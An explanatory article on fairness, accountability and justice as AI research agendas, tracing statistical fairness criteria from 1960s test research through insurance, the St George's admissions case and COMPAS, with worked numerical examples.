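# Fairness, accountability and justice as research agendas in AI: how they entered the field and how they were measured

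## What do fairness, accountability and justice mean as research topics in AI?

Fairness, accountability and justice are overlapping subjects of research in artificial intelligence (AI). They concern computer systems that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or bail. Researchers on fairness study whether such a system treats some groups worse than others. Researchers on accountability study who has to answer for its decisions. Researchers on justice study the arrangement the system serves, and ask whether anyone should be granting loans or bail in that way. Computer scientists do much of the work, together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

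Most of this research belongs to the field of AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper on research with human participants in AI ethics and AI safety, dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems. AI ethics then came to focus on a set of principles that included fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. It is easier to agree with these words than to define them, so an invented example helps: a bank that decides on loans using a model trained on its past loans.

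### How the bank's model decides

The bank has records of several thousand old loans, showing what it knew about each borrower at the time, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data. A learning algorithm searches them for patterns that connect the earlier facts with the later outcome, and produces a model that gives each new applicant a score, roughly an estimated chance of repayment. The bank sets a cut-off, lends to people above it and refuses the rest. The score and cut-off together form a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into classes, in this case "will repay" and "will not repay".

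The training data cover only people to whom the bank lent, so they don't show how the people it turned away would have done. "Repaid" can also be defined in more than one way. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out that defaults vary in how much money the lender recovers and how long recovery may take. In data that the chapter analyses, the US Federal Reserve used a stand-in for repayment: whether, within a set period, a person had fallen 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or had acquired a new collection-agency account or public record item. A bank that used a different stand-in would train a different model and might refuse different people.

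A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Deleting a protected attribute from the data often does little to prevent discrimination, because a model can infer it from other data. Suppose a bank removes every mention of where applicants were born. The length of a person's credit history, their postcode and their transfers of money abroad are each weakly correlated with birthplace, and a model that combines many such correlations can recover most of the deleted information. As *Classification* explains, if birthplace helped to predict repayment before the deletion, the retrained model will tend to find it again in the other columns and behave much as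 before.

### Fairness: who bears the refusals and the errors

Now 2,000 people apply, half of them born in the country and half immigrants. Because the case is invented, we can know what each of them would do with a loan.

| | Native-born | Immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves (true positives) | 720 | 450 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses (false negatives) | 80 | 150 |
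| Would default, but the bank approves (false positives) | 80 | 50 |
| Would default, and the bank refuses (true negatives) | 120 | 350 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome in question occurs. Here 800 of the 1,000 native-born applicants and 600 of the 1,000 immigrants would repay, so the base rates are 80% and 60%. This example treats repayment as the positive outcome, so a false negative is a person who would have repaid but gets no loan, and a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. Lenders often call default the positive outcome instead, because that is what they are trying to detect. The two kinds of error then swap names, which causes a lot of confusion.

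Whether the bank treats immigrants unfairly depends on which figures are compared. It refuses half of the immigrants and only a fifth of the native-born. The bank can reply that more immigrants default, and that even a flawless model would approve 800 native-born applicants and 600 immigrants. An immigrant can answer that the bank refuses 150 of the 600 immigrants who would have repaid (25%), but only 80 of the 800 such native-born applicants (10%), so a creditworthy immigrant is two and a half times as likely to be refused. The bank can also point out, correctly, that exactly 90% of the applicants it approves repay in both groups.

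Everyone in this dispute has the arithmetic right, but they disagree about which number should be equal. Group fairness requires that some statistic of a system's decisions, such as an error rate, be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of versions, several of which cannot all hold at once when base rates differ between groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand be treated similarly, whatever their group.

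Equalizing one measure across groups can also make another worse. If the bank had to approve 650 people from each group, even if it knew who would repay, it would turn away 150 native-born applicants who would have repaid and lend to 50 immigrants who would not. A default also hurts the borrower, who ends up with a debt and a worse credit record.

Real lending data show similar gaps. The Federal Reserve figures in *Classification* give 2003 credit scores and account performance for 174,047 people. The chapter assumes that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. If lenders set score cut-offs purely for profit, creditworthy Asian applicants would get loans at twice the rate of creditworthy Black applicants. If they set cut-offs to equalise approval rates, then among unreliable borrowers, Black applicants would get loans at more than three times the rate of Asian applicants.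 The six-to-one ratio is illustrative, so the exact gaps matter less than the fact that changing the rule changes who is harmed.

### Accountability: who must explain, to whom, and what follows

Suppose one of the 150 immigrants whom the bank wrongly refused has a credit file that lists somebody else's debt. She could explain the error to a loan officer. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, uses a similar case to show that an applicant who deals only with software may have no opportunity to correct the file. She may also not find out who made the decision, because the bank bought the model from a supplier, the supplier relied on a credit bureau, and each can blame the others.

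The refused loan applicant needs someone with a duty to explain the refusal and someone else with the power to judge the explanation, neither of which equal error rates would provide. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government that researchers on algorithms later took up, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. In the loan case, the actor might be the bank and the forum a financial regulator or a court, and the consequences could range from a reversed decision to a fine. In algorithmic accountability, the actor is whoever builds or uses the algorithm.

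Fairness and accountability research overlap in the algorithmic audit, a systematic test of an algorithm's behaviour against a stated standard. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a bank as its example of fairness in practice. The bank checks its credit-scoring models for unequal approval and error rates across demographic groups, records the findings and takes steps against bias before using the models. This could make its lending fairer, but it does not make the bank accountable to anyone if nobody outside can see, challenge or act on the findings.

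Transparency, meaning openness about how a system works and what it does, usually stands beside fairness and accountability because both depend on it. Outsiders need records of a bank's decisions to count its errors, and a court needs to be given the reasons for a decision before it can weigh them. A 2014 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, was titled *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Its announcement quoted a White House report's warning about an "opaque decision-making environment". The field's specialist conference is likewise called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). But openness alone is not enough. If the bank published its scoring formula, the woman with the wrong debt on her file would understand her refusal better but might still have no one to appeal to. Bovens makes the same point about governments: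 open files give a forum information to work with but do not create one. Transparency has its own large technical literature, which appears below only for comparison.

### Justice: whether to lend this way at all

Even if the bank equalises its error rates and sets up an appeals office that works, one can still object to the whole practice. Immigrants in the example repay less often, and the reasons may lie outside the bank. Employers discount foreign qualifications and pay less, credit bureaus have no record of debts repaid abroad, and landlords ask newcomers for larger deposits. Each of these practices may look sensible to the people who follow it, but together they leave immigrants with less money and shorter credit histories. This is called structural injustice, meaning disadvantage that institutions and habits produce together, without any single wrongdoer. A model that predicts repayment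 perfectly will treat that disadvantage as a fact about the applicants, and the bank will charge them more as a result.

Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens ought to be shared among people. In lending, this involves more than comparing a scoring system's errors across two groups. It includes whether people who have had fewer chances should pay more to borrow or be refused credit altogether. It also includes whether credit is an ordinary product or something closer to schooling, which a society might owe to everyone on decent terms, and who gave banks the right to settle these questions with a score.

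*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that questions of legitimacy should come before any comparison of groups. It says that arguing over fair shares within a basically unjust institution is at best a waste of time and at worst makes the institution seem respectable. In its example, making facial analysis software equally accurate for every racial group does not address the concerns of people who fear that the authorities will use it to oppress them.

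In the bank's defence, somebody has to ration credit, and software applies one rule to everyone, while two loan officers may treat identical applicants differently. The chapter accepts that automation brings consistency but denies that consistency is enough to justify a rule. A coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes is consistent, but has no good reason for the rule. A lender needs such a reason, and in the invented case the bank has at least part of one, since its scores do predict repayment. The researchers on justice dispute whether that is reason enough.

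Researchers have studied these questions less than they have studied error rates. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes an extensive literature on when automated decisions are fair and comparatively little on why those in control are entitled to make them. Convenience may partly explain the difference, since a programmer can compute an error rate in an afternoon. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" may be too unspecific to guide changes to a model or its training. The complaint has some merit, but it assumes that the remedy lies in the model.

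### Neighbouring fields and their borders

Three broader labels recur in the literature. AI ethics is research on the moral questions AI raises. Stanford HAI uses "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for the practices and rules meant to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial. Its counts of responsible AI papers cover privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems.

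Studies define these fields differently, so their counts differ too. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), restricts AI ethics to harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and AI safety to work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Suppose a researcher tests whether the bank's model stays accurate when a recession changes who applies. Roytburg and Miller, who treat robustness to changed conditions as a core concern of safety, would probably count the paper as safety research. Silva would classify it as reliability research, outside both ethics and safety. Governments sometimes define safety more broadly still. The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of scientific evidence for policymakers, includes risks to the labour market, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International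 AI safety report 2026* (2026). Counts of "responsible AI" papers include safety papers, so researchers must separate those out before using the counts to compare ethics with safety.

### Why conferences are the usual evidence

AI researchers publish their main results mostly at yearly conferences, while physicists and historians use journals and books. Researchers submit finished papers by a deadline, other researchers referee them, and the conference presents and publishes those that pass. The computer scientist Boaz Barak notes in *Computer Science Should Stay Young* (Communications of the ACM) that such conferences are generally the most prestigious outlets in computer science, unlike in most other fields.

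The largest general meetings include NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and AAAI, named after the association that runs it. For 2025, NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track and accepted 5,290, just under a quarter, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers. The specialist meetings had far fewer papers that year. Silva counts 206 at FAccT and 238 at AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society).

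Researchers spend months on an accepted paper, and referees have judged its topic and result worth including. Lists of accepted papers are the usual evidence of what researchers in the field focus on, because they are public, complete for each year and comparable from one year to the next. Preprints, the drafts that researchers post online, are more numerous and harder to use. Roytburg and Miller exclude them because nobody has refereed them, many reappear as conference papers and would be counted twice, and no one could search all of them for relevant work.

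Conference lists, however, miss more work on some of the three agendas than on others. Stanford HAI cautions that the six conferences it tracks do not represent all research on responsible AI. Lawyers and philosophers seldom write for them. Bovens published his definition of accountability in the *European Law Journal*, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* relies on several articles from American law reviews. A count of conference papers would miss all of these but include most new formulas for comparing error rates.

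## Where did the study of unfair algorithms begin before machine learning took it up?

Psychologists who studied school and job tests in the 1960s developed the earliest statistical definitions of a fair decision. A test works much like the bank's model, but uses an applicant's answers instead of a credit record. By 1976 they had defined several of the measures that computer scientists now use, and soon afterwards they largely stopped this work. Insurers, a London medical school and a handful of data-mining researchers then ran into the same problems.

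### Fair tests after the Civil Rights Act

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covered universities that took federal money and employers with 15 or more workers, and many of them used standardised tests to select applicants. Critics asked whether these tests discriminated in ways the Act forbade. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how researchers tried to answer this question with statistics.

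T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1966. She used a single regression line, the straight line that best predicts college grades from test scores, for all students. A test was biased against a group if the line consistently predicted lower grades than that group earned, and biased towards the group if it consistently predicted higher ones. Cleary checked the SAT, the American college entrance test, at three state-supported colleges. She identified Black students from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they earned. That could mean that the test favoured them, or that the grades were more biased than the test.

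In 1971, Robert L. Thorndike objected that others in the debate had assumed the outcome measure was perfectly relevant and unbiased. He also wanted to judge how an institution used a test, as well as the scores themselves. Under his criterion, the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group.

An invented example shows how the two criteria conflict. A college has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and its test has only two results, high and low. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would graduate. The college admits all the high scorers and nobody else.

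| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, all admitted | 50 | 20 |
| High scorers who would graduate | 40 | 16 |
| Low scorers, all refused | 50 | 80 |
| Low scorers who would have graduated | 10 | 16 |
| Everyone who could graduate | 50 | 32 |
| Number admitted ÷ number who could graduate | 1 | 0.625 |

The test meets Cleary's criterion because a given score means the same chance of graduating in either group. The college fails Thorndike's criterion because it admits 50 people from group A, where 50 could graduate, but only 20 from group B, where 32 could. To admit as many people from group B as could graduate, it would have to accept 12 low scorers from that group while refusing 50 people from group A with the same score and the same chance of graduating. Thorndike himself wrote that the two definitions "will always be in conflict".

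The same table illustrates two more criteria from 1973. Nancy Cole proposed that capable applicants should have an equal chance of admission in every group. The table fails this test, because 40 of 50 capable applicants from group A are admitted (80%) but only 16 of 32 from group B (50%). Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, a rule that those admitted should succeed at equal rates in every group. The table meets this rule, with a success rate of 80% in both groups. In the loan example, the refused immigrants' argument matches Cole's criterion and the bank's matches Linn's. Machine-learning researchers later published Cole's criterion as "equality of opportunity" and Linn's as "predictive parity".

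In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed the rival definitions of fairness in one notation, using correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together. Given how strongly real success correlates with group membership and with test scores, each definition fixes how strongly the scores may correlate with group membership.

| Criterion | Permitted correlation between group and score | If *g* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5 |
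|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | *g* ÷ *q* | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | *g* | 0.2 |
| Group affects score only through ability | *g* × *q* | 0.1 |
| Scores unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's and Thorndike's values are equal only if the test is perfect (*q* = 1) or if group membership has no correlation with success (*g* = 0). Machine-learning researchers proved related impossibility theorems about 45 years later. Oddly, under Cleary's criterion, the worse the test predicts, the more its scores must differ by group to count as fair. If *g* is 0.2 and *q* is below 0.2, the required correlation would exceed 1, so no test could meet the criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the translation into correlations is exact only when the quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve.

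### Why the test researchers stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. Research on statistical definitions of fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterward. The definitions contradicted each other, and researchers could not choose between them on statistical grounds. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen argued that year that the criteria obscured the real problem, finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. They wanted institutions to state how much they valued each possible result, including more equal opportunity, and then choose the policy with the highest expected value. Linn likewise wrote in 1976 that each model already contained values and that researchers should deal with them openly.

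The public debate was about whether to keep using the tests. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, and in 1974 the NAACP demanded the suspension of any test not corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing feared that interviews would be more subjective. Calculating a ratio of selected to successful applicants did little to settle this dispute. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of the work on test fairness disappointing and noted that the profession's views of fairness often clashed with the public's.

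In 1981, when there was still no agreed theory of fairness, the US employment service began to rank each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, without any prior public debate. This "race-norming" became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

One technique that survived among test designers, differential item functioning, compares people of equal ability from different groups and flags any question that one group answers correctly less often. Designers usually take the total test score as the measure of ability, so the method could miss a bias that runs through the whole test. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart in machine learning in 2018. They suggested one for loans, which would compare the incomes of people from different groups who have the same predicted chance of repayment. They also found that machine-learning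 researchers had mostly overlooked Thorndike's question of whether fairness is a property of a model or of how it is used. The question matters in practice because a bank can change who gets a loan by moving the cut-off without changing the model.

### Insurance and the idea that accuracy is fairness

Insurers had been arguing over a criterion similar to Cleary's since the nineteenth century. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces attempts to settle questions of fairness by calculation back to the 1620s, when English mathematicians drew up tables of fair terms for leases of church land. The closest parallel to present disputes dates from 1881, when the US life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began to penalise Black policyholders in their rates, citing racial differences in average mortality. Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts,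 proposed a ban in 1884. His opponents cited mortality statistics, while Chappelle and his allies stressed Black Americans' potential to achieve equality in the future. The bill passed, and five more states adopted similar ones.

Chappelle could win without showing that the death rates were wrong, because he objected to using them at all. Insurers faced a similar objection in the 1970s, when civil rights and feminist activists attacked the sorting of customers by risk. The industry answered with advertisements for "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for her own risk and that an accurate price is therefore fair. Insurers also had a commercial reason to sort people finely. As MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly fair algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* explains, a company that classifies risks more precisely can attract the customers who cost less to insure and leave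 the rest to its competitors. By the early 1980s the industry had defeated the campaign for a federal law requiring equal insurance terms for men and women.

Ochigame sees one real change since the 1970s, when insurers equated fairness with accurate prediction. Most researchers on algorithms now treat fairness as a separate goal that may conflict with accuracy or profit. Ochigame argues that both approaches leave out the political question of whether companies should sort people by risk at all. Barry and Charpentier (2022) give a more mixed account in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, finding that some algorithmic biases renew older ones and others reverse the earlier pattern.

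### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and, the school hoped, to make the choices more consistent. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

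The panel's choices had been discriminatory, and the program copied them. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, which may have denied as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants an interview each year. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most colleagues ostracised him and that he was told he had forfeited any chance of a professorship.

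The program was good by the usual standard of prediction, since it did what the panel would have done. The case illustrates Thorndike's objection that checking accuracy against a biased outcome measure will miss the bias. St George's also admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School, so a comparison of student bodies would have drawn suspicion away from St George's.

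The commission criticised the staff as well as the software. Many had no idea what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program does, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage. It also wanted the national application form to include a question about racial origin, because nobody could compare acceptance rates by race without that information.

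Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, supplied a vocabulary for such cases in 1996, in a paper called "Bias in Computer Systems". They divided bias by its origin, into three kinds that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises:

- Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. The St George's program fits, since it took its preferences from the panel.
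- Technical bias comes from technical constraints. Suppose a college draws lots among equally good applicants, but a flaw in its random-number generator favours names near the end of the list. Nobody intended the advantage, and no social prejudice lies behind it.
- Emergent bias arises in use. Suppose a bank designs a scoring program when nearly all its customers have salaried jobs. Twenty years later many are freelancers, and the unchanged program marks them down for irregular income.

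The division is useful because each kind calls for a different remedy. An engineer can repair the random-number generator without asking what fairness is. At St George's somebody had to decide what the panel should have been looking for. Even a thorough test of the bank's program on the day it was finished could have found nothing, so the bank would need to keep checking. CSLI Publications later printed the paper in a collection edited by Friedman, directly before a paper by Nissenbaum on accountability.

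### Discrimination-aware data mining

In 2008, computer scientists in data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records, began to build tools for finding and removing discrimination. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules, which have the form "if an applicant has these features, refuse credit". They showed that deleting every rule or column that mentions a protected attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone can combine the remaining rules with outside knowledge.

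*Data mining for discrimination discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2010) automated the search for indirect discrimination such as redlining, which is named after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. In an invented example, a bank refuses 70 of 100 applicants from one district under a rule that mentions only the district. Census data show that 80% of the residents belong to an ethnic minority, and the applicants match the residents. At most 20 of the refusals went to other applicants, so the bank refused at least 50 of the 80 minority applicants, or 62.5%. If it refuses 20% of applicants elsewhere, the comparison reveals a racial disparity without any record of the applicants' race. The paper tested its method on German credit records and a financial dataset.

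The work had close ties to law. *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) set out a research plan and had co-authors from legal institutes and faculties in Bologna, Tilburg, Rotterdam and Leiden. Like the test researchers after 1964, these researchers had anti-discrimination statutes to work from.

Researchers who detect discrimination in old records still have to work out how to learn from those records. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed correcting the training data before any learning starts. In their small example, an employer accepted four of the five men who applied for a job and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points.

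One of their methods, reweighing, gives some records more influence than others. It first calculates how many people would fall into each combination of sex and result if the two were unrelated. Half of the 10 applicants are women and 60% of all applicants succeeded, so the expected number of successful women is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3. The data contain two, so the method divides the expected number by the actual number and gives each successful woman a weight of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. It does the same for the other combinations.

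| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight of each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men refused | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women refused | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

These weights give both sexes an acceptance rate of 60%. A learning algorithm then trains on the weighted records, counting a person with a weight of 2 twice. In the same example, a more intrusive method relabels one refused woman as accepted and one accepted man as refused, choosing the two who seem closest to the borderline.

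Kamiran and Calders also measured the effect of deleting the protected attribute. They trained decision trees, models that classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on several public datasets. On US census data, where the task was to predict high income, the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex included and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92. The effect of deletion therefore depends on what else is in the data. A third method, which duplicates some borderline records and drops others, cut the US gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

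The apparently small loss of accuracy is hard to judge because, as at St George's, accuracy is measured against the recorded results. In some of the cases that motivated the research, those results came from prejudiced decisions. Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on accuracy is debatable in such cases, but they keep the measure because any correction would require guessing which records are wrong. Their definition of discrimination is also open to question, because it compares acceptance rates and ignores differences in qualification. The last row of Darlington's table does much the same, and Darlington called it "starkly simple" and did not pursue it.

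### Treating similar people similarly

Equal acceptance rates can also hide bad treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a firm that passes over a minority's qualified members and meets its quota by deliberately choosing unqualified ones, so that their failure will justify excluding the group later. The paper therefore defines fairness by how individuals are treated. It appeared at a theoretical computer science conference in 2012, two years before the NeurIPS workshop on fairness.

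Its condition is that the treatment of any two people may differ no more than the people themselves do:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them for the task at hand, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. M(x) gives x's chances of each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. For a loan that the bank either grants or refuses, D is the difference in the chance of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have between 60% and 80%.

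The condition concerns chances because a firm cut-off would break it by giving two nearly identical applicants on either side of the line chances of 100% and 0%. Decisions must therefore be partly random, which a refused applicant may find hard to accept. A lender can always satisfy the condition by giving everybody the same chance, but it would lose money. Dwork and colleagues instead let the lender pursue its own goals as far as the condition permits, and show that linear programming, a standard method, finds the best solution efficiently.

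Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness. For example, a lender might have 1,000 potential customers, 100 of whom belong to a minority. If 90 people in the minority and 90 of the others have low credit scores, and the distance measure puts low scorers far from high scorers, a hostile lender could show all 180 low scorers an advertisement designed to drive them away. It would treat similar people identically, yet lose 90% of its minority customers and only 10% of the rest. The paper proposes "fair affirmative action" for such cases. The lender must equalise outcomes between the groups and treat similar people similarly within each group, but may relax the similarity condition between members of different groups.

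The framework depends on the distances, and the paper calls justifying them one of its most challenging parts. It suggests that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation propose them, and that they should be public and open to revision. In the loan example, an immigrant with a two-year credit history and a native-born applicant with a ten-year one are far apart if distance is based on length of credit history, but may be very close if it is based on willingness and ability to repay, which the bank cannot observe directly.

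Robert Guion, a psychologist who studied employment tests, had met the same difficulty in 1966. He defined unfair discrimination as giving people who are equally likely to succeed on the job unequal chances of being hired, and he recognised that employers have to estimate the likelihood of success because they cannot observe it. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat his definition as a special case of individual fairness. The related-work discussion in *Fairness Through Awareness* covers philosophy, economics and the sharing of computer resources, but not the testing literature. Dwork and colleagues also allow the distances to be adjusted deliberately, for instance by treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of another, on the view that unequal schooling has hidden the disadvantaged group's potential. Their method works equally well with either set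 of distances, so it cannot be used to determine which is right.

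## How did fairness become a field within machine learning?

Moritz Hardt, who had co-written *Fairness Through Awareness*, took the subject to machine-learning researchers in December 2014, when he and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Montreal. Just over three years later, the workshop had grown into a conference with more than 450 attendees. In the meantime, the new field's central technical problem had emerged from a dispute between journalists and a software company over a score that a Florida county used for people awaiting trial.

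### A day in Montreal

The workshop was partly a response to the White House. In early 2014 President Obama called for a 90-day review of big data. The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and recommended more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". The organisers took up that call in their announcement on the NeurIPS website, asking which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and whether there were practical ways to test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy.

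mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a blog post by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, gives a participant's view. O'Neil had left a job in industry in 2011 to study these questions, and as far as she knew nobody else was thinking about them. In Montreal she found people from law, computer science and policy exchanging ideas. "This is what progress feels like!" she wrote.

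The speakers meant different things by fairness. Sorelle Friedler presented a way to rank people only against others in their own group, so that a mathematics department could fill 40% of its places with the highest-ranked women and the rest with the highest-ranked men. O'Neil called this essentially affirmative action and liked it for that reason. The method also resembled race-norming, which Congress had banned. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records to prove that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone, whatever the algorithm was. Michael Tschantz described experiments with simulated Google users, in which "men" saw many more advertisements about jobs paying over $200,000 than "women" did. According to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hanna Wallach pointed out that patterns that hold on average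 across a large dataset may fail for smaller groups within it.

The participants also decided that they needed striking examples to persuade policymakers, because, in O'Neil's words, people respond to stories about "innocent victims that have been wronged". In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published such a story.

### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial tool, then sold by Northpointe, that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people arriving in jail answered a questionnaire, and the software used their answers to produce scores from 1 to 10. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

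ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. A check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor municipal offences. It treated every medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores.

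| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with higher scores who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |

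Reoffending is the positive outcome here, so a false positive is someone who got a higher score but was not arrested again, and who may have stayed in jail because of the score. In the loan example, the false negatives suffered, because repayment was the positive outcome. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

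Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company objected that ProPublica's error rates ignored the two groups' different base rates. It preferred to test whether a higher score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants. By ProPublica's own figures it nearly did, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested. Other researchers reanalysed the data and also found that the scores indicated about the same risk for both groups.

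Northpointe also accused ProPublica of technical errors. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a serious one. ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling the two-year dataset, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the last two rows of the table but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

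Both sides used arrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference in reoffending rates, and some predictions will appear correct only because of the policing. As at St George's, the outcome measure may have been biased, and neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's could have detected the problem. Researchers nevertheless reused the Broward County records for years as one of a few standard datasets for testing new methods.

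### Naming the rival criteria

Computer scientists restated the dispute as a choice between definitions of fairness. In the formulas below, Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the model's yes-or-no decision, S is its score and A is a person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that a member of group a receives a positive decision.

- Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in every group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) must be equal for all groups. COMPAS gave higher scores to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, so it fails.
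- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) must be equal for all groups, both when y = 1 and when y = 0. ProPublica's complaint was in effect that COMPAS violated this condition.
- Calibration requires a score to carry the same risk in every group, so P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) must be equal for all groups at each score s. Predictive parity applies the same idea to a yes-or-no decision, and Northpointe used it in its defence.

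Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalised odds to machine learning in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates across groups, where the positive outcome is the desirable one. This is the same criterion Nancy Cole proposed in 1973. Applied to lending, it means that people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

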